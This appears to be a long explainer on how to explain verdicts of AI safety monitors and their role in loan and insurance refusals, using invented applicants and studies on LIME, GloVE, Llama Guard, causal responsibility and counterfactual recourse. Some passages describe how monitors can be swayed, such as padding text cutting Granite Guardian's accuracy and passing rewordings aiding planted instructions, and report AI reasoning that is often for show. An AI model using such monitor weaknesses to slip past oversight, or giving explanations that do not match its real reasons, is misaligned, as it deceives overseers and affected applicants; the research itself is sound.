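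These scores, on which LIME and SHAP do badly, measure how sensible the highlighted words look, not how faithful the explanation is. If a classifier reacts to an odd word, a faithful explanation should highlight that word, and would score worse for it. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between an explanation's faithfulness and its overlap with the words that people had marked. In Ana's case, an explanation that left out the harmless payslip sentence would look more sensible but be wrong.

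#### GloVE: explaining the monitor's whole policy

An explanation of one verdict doesn't reveal how the monitor treats other letters. Gajcin and colleagues tried to summarise a monitor's policy as a list of rules. In the first stage, a language model suggests concepts that might support each possible verdict. LIME then finds the words that influenced the monitor, and another language model discards any concept that those words don't support. For the question about fish, the resulting explanation is "harmful" because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and the genuine inquiry.

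The second stage, GloVE, groups similar concepts from many such explanations and labels each group. A separate tool checks that the original concepts imply the label. GloVE then turns the groups into rules that link each verdict to a concept that supports it and to the concepts that count against it.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the rules on two monitors, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard. The table gives *fidelity*, the share of prompts on which the rules' verdict matches the monitor's. GELPE is an older method that builds a decision tree from influential words.

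| Test collection | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

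The highest figures, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative because those datasets consist almost entirely of harmful requests. A rule that called everything harmful would agree with a competent monitor nearly every time. XSTest is closer to Ana's situation because it includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. On XSTest, GloVE's rules matched Granite Guardian on 74% of prompts and Llama Guard on only 60%, while random guessing would match about half. GELPE matched Llama Guard on 63%, but this is no better in practice, because its F1 score of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 suggests that it missed almost all the prompts Llama Guard had flagged.

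Fidelity also compares only verdicts, so it can hide differences in the reasons for them, as the paraphrasing tests suggest. When Gajcin and colleagues pasted unrelated text before and after the prompts in OpenAIMod, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. They count this as a strength of the rules, which is fair if the aim is a stable policy. But the rules are an incomplete explanation of Granite Guardian, because they leave out the strong effect of the amount of irrelevant text around a request.

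For their user study, Gajcin and colleagues had 18 coworkers read either GloVE's rules or GELPE's and then predict Llama Guard-style verdicts of "harmful" or "harmless" for ten prompts from XSTest. The GloVE group got 60% right and the GELPE group 58%, which is not a significant difference, though participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful. The researchers concede that participants struggled to understand the rules. Most loan applicants would probably struggle more, since the participants worked at a technology company.

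### How faithful are the reasons that monitors give themselves?

Some monitors mark or quote the evidence for their own verdicts, and researchers can remove that evidence to test whether the verdicts depend on it. Islam and Surdeanu did this with LEG, a monitor that marks words. For a version trained and tested on the AEGIS 2.0 collection, masking the word LEG had marked most confidently lowered F1 from 86.5 to 66.7, and masking three words lowered it to 40.4. On another collection, WildGuardMix, masking three words lowered F1 only from 87.1 to 77.0, so the marked words mattered much less there.

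*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports a similar test of ARBITER. This monitor generates an argument that a prompt is safe, then one that it is unsafe, compares the two, and returns a label with the phrases that support it. Before deletion, ARBITER's average probability that the test prompts were unsafe was 0.99. Deleting all the cited phrases lowered this by between 0.439 and 0.808, depending on the training and test collections.

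The cited phrases matter, but they aren't always the whole explanation. In the weakest case, the average probability was still 0.561 with every cited phrase removed, so much of what drove the verdict lay elsewhere in the prompt. The test also used only prompts that really were unsafe, which means it doesn't show whether the phrases are equally reliable when the monitor raises a false alarm, as it did with Ana.

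Neither test compared the marked words with random ones, which could matter a great deal. Basu and Chakraborty studied written reasoning from ten advanced models on six tasks, removing the steps that seemed most important. The usual deletion measure and their comparison with random steps led to different conclusions about comprehensiveness in 44% of cases, and the usual measure was more favourable in 92% of those. For one Llama model answering common-sense questions, the usual score was an excellent 0.95, but the selected steps beat random ones only 19% of the time, because removing almost any step damaged the answer.

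ARBITER's written argument seems less reliable than its quotations. Two people read its reasoning on 200 prompts and judged that the final weighing of the arguments agreed with the label in about 85% of cases. In the other 15%, a firm that passed the reasoning on to a customer would give them an argument that didn't lead to the monitor's verdict.

Even the 85% shows only that the reasoning and the label are consistent. A model can assign a label because of one word and then write a sensible argument that never mentions the word, a risk Gajcin and colleagues warn about.

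Before repeating a monitor's written reason to an applicant, a lender can at least try to disprove it. If the reason cites particular words, the lender can replace them with ordinary text and run the monitor again. If the file is still blocked, the reason is incomplete or wrong.

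## What does a faithful explanation of the verdict reveal about the outcome?

Suppose the lender has run every check and knows for certain that the payslip sentence pushed Ana's letter to 0.91. Its explanation of the monitor is now perfectly faithful. What that tells her about the loan depends on how the lender combines the monitor with the credit score:

Approve if credit score ≥ 560 and monitor's value < 0.50

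Failing either condition leads to a refusal, but occlusion involves only the second, because it compares the monitor's values with and without each part of the file and doesn't use the credit score. The full list of occlusion scores is a *map* of the monitor. If the lender replaced its credit model with any other but kept the same monitor and Ana's file unchanged, every number in the map would stay the same.

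| Credit model | Ana's result | Payslip sentence | Account number | Salary line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's formula | Pass (560) | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, but with 50 points off per missed payment | Fail (540) | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| A rule that fails every woman | Fail | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

So Ana can't use the map to work out which credit model the lender has, whether she passed it, or why. She can't even rule out the openly discriminatory one. The same goes for gradients, LIME and Shapley values if the lender computes them from the monitor alone. A more faithful method wouldn't help, because the monitor never contained the missing information.

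The small numbers in the map could also mislead Ana. The salary line scores 0.01, so she might think her salary hardly mattered to her application. But that score measures only how much the line affected the detector's verdict, and the credit formula adds two points for every extra thousand of income.

If Ana also knows the threshold and that every block ends an application, she can still learn from the map that the flagged sentence was a *sufficient reason* for the refusal, meaning that it guaranteed a refusal whatever her finances were. She can't tell whether her finances would have led to a refusal without it.

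That requires an explanation of the credit model. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain models that predict whether a borrower will default. They call the task straightforward when the model adds up separate factors, as the lender's formula does, and harder when factors interact. Adding a monitor creates an interaction even if the credit formula has none, because extra points do not help an applicant whose file is blocked.

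### Four applicants

Two more invented applicants, Carla and Dan, have the same finances as Ben, so all three would score 530.

Carla's file passes the monitor, and the lender refuses her because of her score. The monitor then blocks the first draft of her refusal letter because it contains another customer's account number. A faithful explanation of that verdict would give the account number as the main reason. This would explain why the lender rewrote the letter, but not why it had already refused her.

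Dan's employer wrote the same sentence as Ana's, but his lender sends blocked files to a loan officer. The officer sees that the letter is harmless, works out Dan's score and refuses him because of that score. The map explains why the file went to the officer, but not why the officer refused him.

Ana and Ben are harder to tell apart. If their letters have the same wording, their maps are identical. Yet without the block, the lender would have approved Ana and refused Ben.

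*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a measure that captures the differences between the four. A cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, each supporter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one vote mattered.

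| Applicant | Score | What the monitor flagged | Outcome without the flag | Verdict's responsibility for the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 560 | Employer's letter | Approved | 1 |
| Ben | 530, never computed | Employer's letter | Refused | 1/2 |
| Carla | 530 | Draft of the refusal letter | Refused | 0 |
| Dan | 530 | Employer's letter | Refused | 0 |

Ben and Dan differ even though both had a flagged letter and would have failed on their scores. Ben's block would have lost him the loan even with perfect finances. Changing only one other fact, his second missed payment, would make his refusal depend on the block. If Dan had had perfect finances, the officer would have dismissed the alarm and approved him.

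*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, reports that the more responsible an event was for an outcome, the better people tend to think it explains that outcome. By that standard, the flagged sentence explains Ana's refusal well, Ben's less well, and Dan's not at all.

#### When a referral does make a difference

Dan's case resembles a puzzle in Halpern's (2015) *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. An engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. The switch affected how the train arrived, but most people wouldn't call it a cause of the arrival.

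This depends on both tracks being open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a similar switch that sends power to one of two light bulbs. If the other bulb is broken, flipping the switch does cause the room to light up. Dan's referral would likewise have mattered if the officer had been stricter than the software. Suppose Dan had scored exactly 560 and the officer refused all borderline cases. Without the alarm, the software would have approved him, so the alarm would be one cause of the refusal. Dan would still need to be told about the officer's rule, which isn't in the map either.

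### Ben's two reasons

Ben's refusal is an example of *overdetermination*, because the block and the low score were each enough to refuse him. Under the usual legal test, the "but for" test, a factor caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither the block nor the score passes this test, because Ben would have failed on his score without the block, and the monitor would still have blocked him if his score had been better.

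The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation partly to handle such cases. In Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Her throw clearly caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later if she hadn't thrown.

In the 2015 version of the definition, one may hold some facts as they actually were while changing the supposed cause. In Ben's case, there are three facts to consider:

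- the monitor blocked his file
- he had two missed payments
- the lender did not fail him on his score, because it never computed one.

If we remove the block and hold the last fact fixed, Ben is no longer refused, so the block is a cause. If we instead remove one of his missed payments, the block still stops him whichever other facts we hold fixed, so his missed payments are not a cause. This agrees with the American rule that a lender may cite only factors it actually considered.

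Philosophers call this *preemption*, because the block took effect before the other reason could. Nearly all of them accept that the preempting event is a cause, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a woman with a terminal disease who dies because her doctors accidentally give her too much morphine. If the hospital told her family only about the overdose, it would name the true cause of death, but they might believe that she would otherwise have recovered. Ben could make the same mistake about his loan if he heard only about the payslip sentence.

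(His degree of 1/2 also involves a judgement. Chockler and Halpern's definition can give the block a degree of 1, but only by imagining that the lender unblocked Ben's file and then overlooked his missed payments. They suggest excluding unreasonable scenarios like this one, which brings the degree down to 1/2.)

#### If both systems had run

Suppose the lender had run the monitor and the credit model side by side, and Ben had failed both, with neither failure coming first. Halpern illustrates this kind of case with a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist, either of which would have been enough. Each is a cause under the older versions of the definition, while under the 2015 version the two together are the cause and each is only part of it. Under every version, an explanation that mentioned only the monitor's block would leave out the credit model's result, which counted just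 as much.

So the answer depends on details of the lender's software that Ben can't see. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that judgements about causes are also partly subjective, because they depend on which facts someone chooses to include in the causal model. The definition of actual causation isn't settled either. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them. Whichever definition Ben prefers, he needs to know both that the monitor blocked him and that he would have failed on his score.

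Because the lender never scores blocked files, it doesn't know which of Ana and Ben would have passed. If half of the people it blocked would have passed, the average degree of responsibility of a block would be 0.75, but neither Ana nor Ben could learn from that average whether they would have passed. To find out, an employee would have to put three figures from each file into the formula.

### How often does a true reason hide another one?

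In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied refusals with several independent reasons. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has too much in assets and also owns a suitable home, either of which is enough to bar it. A language model explained the refusal by citing the assets and the correct regulation. The explanation was true, but the family could have brought its assets under the limit and still been refused because of the home.

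Arunkumar turned seven real sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for US benefits, into programs and checked every possible combination of facts. In the housing rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations that led to a refusal had at least two independent reasons for it. These are counts of possible cases, so real applicants may have several reasons much less often. In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had two or more reasons, resolving just one almost never led to approval.

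Twenty language models wrote explanations of refusals that each had several reasons. For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully described at least one true reason, the person would still have been refused after changing everything the explanation mentioned. Checking whether an explanation cited a true reason did not help identify explanations that would leave the person refused, and it scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

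None of the seven systems had a separate monitor. Adding one gives applicants another independent way to fail, so it can only increase the number of combinations with more than one reason. The 0.49 also points to a risk in how a lender might test its explanations. The lender could confirm beyond doubt that the payslip sentence triggered the block on Ben's file and still not know that he had a second problem.

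### A claim that fails on an exclusion

The mismatch can be even greater in insurance, where people have to describe unpleasant events. In another invented case, Eva, a cook, claims on an accident policy and writes, "During my shift at the restaurant the knife went through my palm and there was blood everywhere." The insurer's safety filter for violent content gives her description a score of 0.88 and blocks it. An employee sees that it's an ordinary injury report and releases it. The insurer's AI then rejects the claim because the policy excludes injuries at work.

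| Part removed | Filter's output | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | |
| "the knife went through my palm and there was blood everywhere" | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| "During my shift at the restaurant" | 0.87 | 0.01 |

The map is faithful, but the phrase that decided the claim ranks last in it. If the insurer sent Eva only this map, she might conclude that it found her account too graphic or suspected her of violence. She would have no reason to look at the exclusion, or to argue that it doesn't apply to her.

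The insurer could still use the filter in a logically valid argument: it rejects every flagged claim for an injury at work, Eva's was one, so it rejected hers. The philosopher Wesley Salmon used a similar argument to show that validity isn't enough for an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts his example: men who regularly take birth control pills don't get pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he doesn't get pregnant. Every statement in the argument is true, but the pills aren't the reason he doesn't get pregnant. Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are harmless in arguments "but fatal in explanations".

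### If both systems read the same file

One could object that a monitor and a decision system are rarely so separate. They often read the same documents, so the monitor's verdict should be evidence about the decision system.

A monitor's verdict can be evidence about the outcome. Suppose a lender's fraud screen and its credit model both react to missed payments. Out of 1,000 applicants, the screen flags 100, of whom 60 would also fail the credit check. Of the other 900, 270 would fail it. Anyone who learns that an applicant was flagged should raise their estimate of the chance that the applicant fails the credit check from 33% to 60%.

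But this evidence comes from the lender's records on 1,000 people. The map of one person's verdict would be the same even if the two systems had nothing in common. The evidence also suggests that the applicant would fail, but not why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this difference with a flagpole. One can calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

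Even two systems that always agreed might do so for different reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that models with similar accuracy can give substantially different explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of an answer consistently helped more to predict its behaviour than explanations from other models that had behaved the same way on that question, even when those models were more capable. An outside explanation may still help. If the fraud screen's map pointed to missed payments, the applicant would at least have found a factor that the credit model also uses. An explanation of a verdict from a detector of planted instructions would reveal much less about the outcome.

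### If the monitor checks the decision itself

A better objection is that some monitors read what the decision system writes, including its reasoning. The argument from the swapped credit models fails for these monitors. If the lender changed its credit model, the written reasoning would change, so the monitor would read a different text and the map could change too. The map could therefore contain information about the decision.

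How much a faithful explanation reveals about the outcome depends on whether the AI's written reasoning led to the decision. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tested this by contradicting the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning and letting the agent continue from there. The final answer stayed nearly the same in about 77% of the 30 cases audited, and Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning was often for show. That may be too harsh, since the agent often noticed and corrected the contradiction later, as a careful reasoner would. The result also depended on the subject, with answers staying nearly the same in 96% of science cases but only 20% of mathematics cases. Calculating a credit score is more like mathematics, so a monitor that reads a lender's calculations may be reading something close to the real reasons, at least when the AI works out the score step by step.

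A monitor could go further and recompute the applicant's eligibility. Suppose a second program calculates Ben's score and blocks any approval below 560. An explanation of its verdict would cite his two missed payments and the 30 points he lacked, which would properly explain why he didn't get the loan. In this case the objection succeeds completely. But this program assesses Ben on the merits, so in that part of its work it is a decision system as well as a monitor. Erste's prototype, which checks corporate loan files against the bank's lending rules, comes close to this, though it can only advise.

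Even then, an explanation of the second program's verdict explains the credit model's decision only if both programs apply the same rules. If the credit model had refused Ben because of his postcode, and the second program had reached the same result for a more respectable reason, the explanation would give Ben that reason instead of the lender's.

### If the verdict changes what the decision system sees

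A monitor's output can also be an input to the decision. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, simulated a bank whose model used a fraud score and a credit score, each from a different company. Explaining the bank's model alone showed that both scores mattered a great deal, which would mean little to an applicant who couldn't see how they were calculated. So they traced each score's influence back to the data used to calculate it. The fraud score depended heavily on how long ago the applicant's oldest account was opened.

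The method works backwards from the final result. Suppose a fraud score lowers an applicant's result by 40 points compared with a typical applicant's, and a mismatch in stated income accounts for three quarters of the gap between their fraud scores. The method then attributes 30 of the 40 points to the mismatch. Each company can do its part of the calculation without revealing its model. Chen and colleagues caution that the method only approximates Shapley values and may suit debugging better than high-stakes decisions.

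In this arrangement, a map of the monitor is part of the explanation, but the 40 points come from the bank's model. If the bank gave the fraud score no weight, the map would be the same, but the mismatch would not have counted against the applicant.

A monitor can change the decision without passing on any score. Suppose Ana's lender removes flagged letters and lets its AI read the rest of the file. Her employer wrote the flagged letter to correct a payslip that put her income at 36,000 instead of 40,000. Without the letter, the AI uses the incorrect income. Her debt payments stay the same, so her debt ratio rises from 45% to 50%. Her score becomes 600 + 72 − 100 − 30 = 542, and the lender refuses her on credit grounds.

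The monitor's verdict caused this refusal just as much as it did when the block ended her application. But Ana would learn from the map only that a sentence had set off a filter, and from an explanation of the credit model only that her income was too low and her debts too high. Even with both explanations, she might not realise that the lender had discarded the letter that gave her correct income.

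## Would a counterfactual explanation tell the person more?

While an attribution describes the file the lender received, a counterfactual explanation describes a different file that would have got the person the loan, which is often what a refused applicant wants to know. Two of the three scholars who had concluded that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation later proposed that firms give people counterfactuals anyway.

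Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better result next time. They thought the GDPR did little for any of these aims. They therefore recommended giving counterfactuals on request even where the law didn't require it, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human had taken part. The CJEU later came close to their proposal when it remarked that a firm might explain how variations in the data would have changed the result.

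### Finding the nearest change

The ideal counterfactual, in this proposal, is the smallest change to a person's data that produces the result they wanted. Wachter and colleagues turn this into a search for an altered record x′ that minimises

λ × (output for x′ − target)² + distance between x and x′

where x is the person's real record. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises straying from the real record. The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. The model stays fixed throughout. Starting from several random points can produce several counterfactuals, which a firm can offer together.

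To measure distance, they divide the change in each feature by how much that feature usually varies, using the median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a person's value and the middle value), and add up the results. Suppose the monitor had let Ben's file through and the lender had refused him on his 530 points. With invented deviations of 10,000 for income, 10 points for debt ratio and 1 for missed payments, his options would be:

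| Change that brings Ben to 560 | Distance |
|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| Debt ratio of 30% instead of 45% | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 |
| Income of 55,000 instead of 40,000 | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 |

The method picks the missed payment. If the lender's customers had more varied incomes, with a deviation of 20,000, the income change would have a distance of 0.75 and the method would pick it instead, even though Ben and the formula would be the same.

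The choice of distance mattered in a test on real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then looked for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. For one Black student, the unweighted distance gave a counterfactual with an earlier grade average of 5.3, which is off the usual four-point scale. The weighted distance left the earlier grades unchanged and raised the exam score from 28 to 33.5. Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the prediction is independent of race, because it reveals only some of the things a result depends on.

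The "black box" in the title stays closed mainly for the person who gets the explanation. Ben can understand that one fewer missed payment would have been enough without knowing the lender's weights. The researchers' search used gradients, which come from inside the model, but a lender can instead run a model on many altered files and see which ones it approves. This would also work for a detector rented from a vendor.

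*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) suggests that it is a bad idea for a lender whose decision system is a language model to ask the model what would have changed its answer. The models tested faced a trade-off between giving counterfactuals that changed their answer and giving small ones. Without further instruction, they tended to suggest changes so large that the result was bound to flip, and an applicant would learn very little from those.

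### How this differs from occlusion

Occlusion already contains a small counterfactual. When the lender deleted the payslip sentence from Ana's letter, the detector's output fell from 0.91 to 0.22, so without that sentence the monitor would have allowed the file. But deletion is a narrow kind of change, and Ben won't get a loan by deleting his income from the application. Wachter and colleagues criticize an earlier method for explaining how software classifies documents because it could only remove words, and couldn't easily add any or adjust a quantity such as income.

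In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) defend removing evidence. In their example, software flags a card payment made abroad. "Removing" the location can mean replacing it with the cardholder's home country, so the approach isn't limited to text. They add that the approach suits decisions that depart from a default. This fits a monitor that allows everything unless it finds something suspicious well, but not a lender, which won't normally approve an empty application.

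Their definition also handles a case where occlusion failed. They define a counterfactual as a set of inputs that changes the decision when altered, when altering any smaller part of the set would not. If Ana's employer had repeated the payslip sentence in a postscript, the counterfactual would be both copies together.

Deletion can also produce a file that nobody would want to submit. In the version of Ana's case where the letter corrects a payslip that understated her income, deleting only "Please disregard the earlier payslip" gets the file past the monitor, but the file no longer shows which payslip is correct. If the lender's AI uses the wrong one, Ana scores 542 and the lender refuses her. A more useful counterfactual would be a rewording that her employer could actually write, perhaps "The March payslip contained an error", tested to confirm that it gets past the detector.

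### The counterfactual has to cover the whole process

The two sentences below sound alike, but for Ben only the first is true:

- Without that sentence, the monitor would have allowed your file.
- Without that sentence, you would have got the loan.

The first counterfactual is about the verdict. The second is about the outcome, and it is false because the lender would then have computed a score of 530. To find out what would have got Ben the loan, the lender has to search over its complete rule, which requires both a credit score of at least 560 and a monitor value below 0.50.

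| Applicant | What would have changed the monitor's verdict | What would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Different wording in the employer's letter | The same |
| Ben | Different wording in the employer's letter | Different wording, and also one fewer missed payment, a debt ratio of 30% or an income of 55,000 |
| Carla | No other customer's account number in the draft | One fewer missed payment, a debt ratio of 30% or an income of 55,000 |
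| Dan | Different wording in the employer's letter | The same three options as Carla, if the loan officer applies the formula |

A counterfactual explanation can trace a decision back through intermediate conclusions to the data behind them. Wachter and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of counterfactuals over the explanations of early medical programs, which could cite a bacterium's shape as the reason for a diagnosis but took the shape as given. If the program had worked out the shape from other data, a counterfactual search would have continued back to those data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues similarly argue that explaining a model's prediction is a different task from explaining a system's decision. For instance, a lender may accept an applicant with a high predicted risk of default if the interest rate is high enough.

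A counterfactual for the whole process tells Ana something that no map of the monitor could, because it changes with the lender's credit model while her map stays the same. If different wording alone would have got her the loan, her finances must have been good enough. If the lender took 50 points off per missed payment, she would score 540 and need 20 more points as well as different wording. Under the rule that fails every woman, she would need different wording and to be a man.

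A single nearest counterfactual would show Ben that new wording and one fewer missed payment would together have changed the result. It would not show him that the new wording is necessary, or that a lower debt ratio or a higher income could replace the change in missed payments. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods for explaining individual results produce the sufficient kind. Ben would be better off knowing both which change he can't avoid and which others he can choose among.

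The lender never scored Ben, but it could copy his file, reword the suspicious sentence and run the credit model on the copy. This would be safe even if somebody had planted the sentence. Dan's case is harder because a loan officer made the decision. The lender can rerun its software, but it can only ask the officer what they would have done.

### From a counterfactual to recourse

Ben can't go back and make a payment he missed, so the nearest change in the data may be no use to him unless the record is wrong.

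Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to changes a person can make. They exclude features such as age and let others change in only one direction, since people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Their method finds the permitted change that is easiest for the person and would lead to approval, and it can also list several options. In one invented example, an applicant could cut their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. For the simple scoring models they study, the method can also prove that no permitted change would help, usually in under a tenth of a second. The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed can't prove this, and its results might include a change to a fixed characteristic.

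For Ben, this rules out the missed payments. He now pays 18,000 a year towards his debts, and a debt ratio of 30% would mean bringing that down to 12,000. His other option is to earn more, but the figure of 55,000 is too high because it was calculated with his debt ratio fixed at 45%. If his payments stay at 18,000, he would need a rise of 8,000 instead of 15,000. An income of 48,000 lowers the ratio to 37.5%, which gives him a score of 600 + 96 − 75 − 60 = 561.

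Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) make this point more generally in *Algorithmic Recourse*. They imagine a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank has a total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, raising the salary to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to reach $225,000. In other cases, a change has side effects that cancel it out, so the person acts on the explanation and is still refused. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to work, in general, only if the features the person changes don't affect any others.

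They propose searching for the easiest set of actions, taking side effects into account. This requires knowing how the features affect each other. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later work proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without a complete causal model, although partial knowledge can make success likely. The lender can work out changes in Ben's debt ratio with simple arithmetic, but it would mostly be guessing how a new job would affect his finances a year later.

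### What the explanation leaves out

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, criticise both counterfactuals and the lists of reasons that American lenders send out, because both mention only a few features. In one example, an applicant learns that a higher income would get her a loan. She finds a better-paid job and applies again, but is refused because the model also counts length of employment, which the job change reset to zero. The explanation was accurate, but it didn't tell her that her length of employment also mattered and that she shouldn't reduce it.

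An undisclosed monitor could cause the same problem. Carla's file passed the monitor, so a counterfactual for her would mention only her finances. If she pays off a loan and sends the lender a corrected bank statement headed "please ignore the previous version", the monitor could block her application because of that heading, even though her credit score now supports it.

Barocas and colleagues also point out that lenders retrain their models, so good advice can go out of date before anyone can follow it. A longer time in a job may help up to a point and then hurt, while more debt may hurt an applicant's chances at a lower income but help at a higher one. Lenders also set interest rates, so a counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan may be useless to someone who would only accept a cheap one. The lender chooses which counterfactual to give, and could pick the most profitable one.

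Their comparison with principal reasons is less one-sided. A counterfactual identifies a small change that would have led to a different decision, while a list of principal reasons gives the factors that counted most against the applicant. Someone who wants to reapply needs to know what to change. But if a decision depended largely on race, a method that searches for the easiest change could hide that and leave the applicant thinking that the result was within their control. Arunkumar also cites user studies in which ordinary reason codes helped people obtain a better result as often as counterfactuals did, at least when there was only one reason for the refusal.

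Several of these objections have replies. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a firm could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set time, even if the model changes. If the process includes a monitor, the promise would have to cover it too, and a lender might be reluctant to freeze a monitor that its vendor keeps updating against new attacks. The lender could instead promise that a person would review any later block.

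Offering several counterfactuals gives the applicant a choice, but Barocas and colleagues warn that enough of them would reveal the model. Ben can already tell from his three options that one missed payment counts as much as 15 points of debt ratio or 15,000 of income, which reveals the relative weights in the lender's formula. For counterfactuals about the monitor, one wording that passes would be enough for Ben, and a list of them would help anyone who wanted to plant a real instruction.

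#### Measuring which features would help

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) try to fix the list of reasons by scoring each feature on the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so it scores 1, and age scores 0.

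Cheon and colleagues then compared these scores with those from SHAP, a method many lenders use to choose the reasons they give for refusals. For one person refused by a model trained on a public credit dataset, the person couldn't change any of the four features that SHAP ranked highest, or changing them wouldn't have changed the result. Only two other features would have helped. They call such lists "reasons without recourse".

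Ben's case shows a limit of Cheon and colleagues' own scores. Over the whole process, each of his features scores zero, because new wording alone leaves him with 530 points and better finances alone leave him blocked. Cheon and colleagues prove that when every score is zero, either nothing the person does can help or the person has to change at least two features together. They suggest adding a warning in the second case. Without one, the lender might wrongly conclude that Ben has no way to get a loan.

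### A test on rules with several reasons

Arunkumar measured how often explanations fail in this way. For each of the study's seven rule systems, Arunkumar drew 30 refusals that had several reasons and 30 that had only one, which made 420 cases. Twenty language models, from small open ones to some of the strongest available, wrote 141,750 explanations. One of these models, Qwen3-14B, then listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons. A program then checked whether any change to those facts would have led to approval, while the person still asked for the same thing. (A student who needs a particular grant gains nothing from advice to apply for a different one.)

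In the public housing case, the explanation that named only the family's assets would score perfectly on the usual tests of accuracy, but it fails this check. An explanation that named both facts would have passed, because the family could have changed both.

An explanation passes if and only if it cites at least one fact from every sufficient reason for the refusal. If it misses one of these reasons entirely, the person can change everything it cites and that reason still guarantees a refusal. Conversely, if changing everything it cites wouldn't reverse the refusal, the remaining facts must contain a complete sufficient reason, and the explanation cited nothing from it. So when the reasons have no facts in common, naming one of them is never enough. In one of the seven systems, the reasons shared a fact about the user's role, so naming any one of them was enough.

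#### Why checking the reasons doesn't help

When a refusal had only one reason, checking whether the explanation cited a true reason was a good way to predict whether it would help the person. This check scored 0.93 for the smaller models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For refusals with several reasons, it scored 0.49 across all 20 models. The number of facts an explanation cited was a better predictor, at 0.75, because a longer list is more likely to cover every reason.

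Language models used as judges had the same blind spot, depending on what they were asked. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, one of them, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97, but another scored only 0.67. A lender that relied on a judge would need to test it on some cases with known answers to find out how reliable it was.

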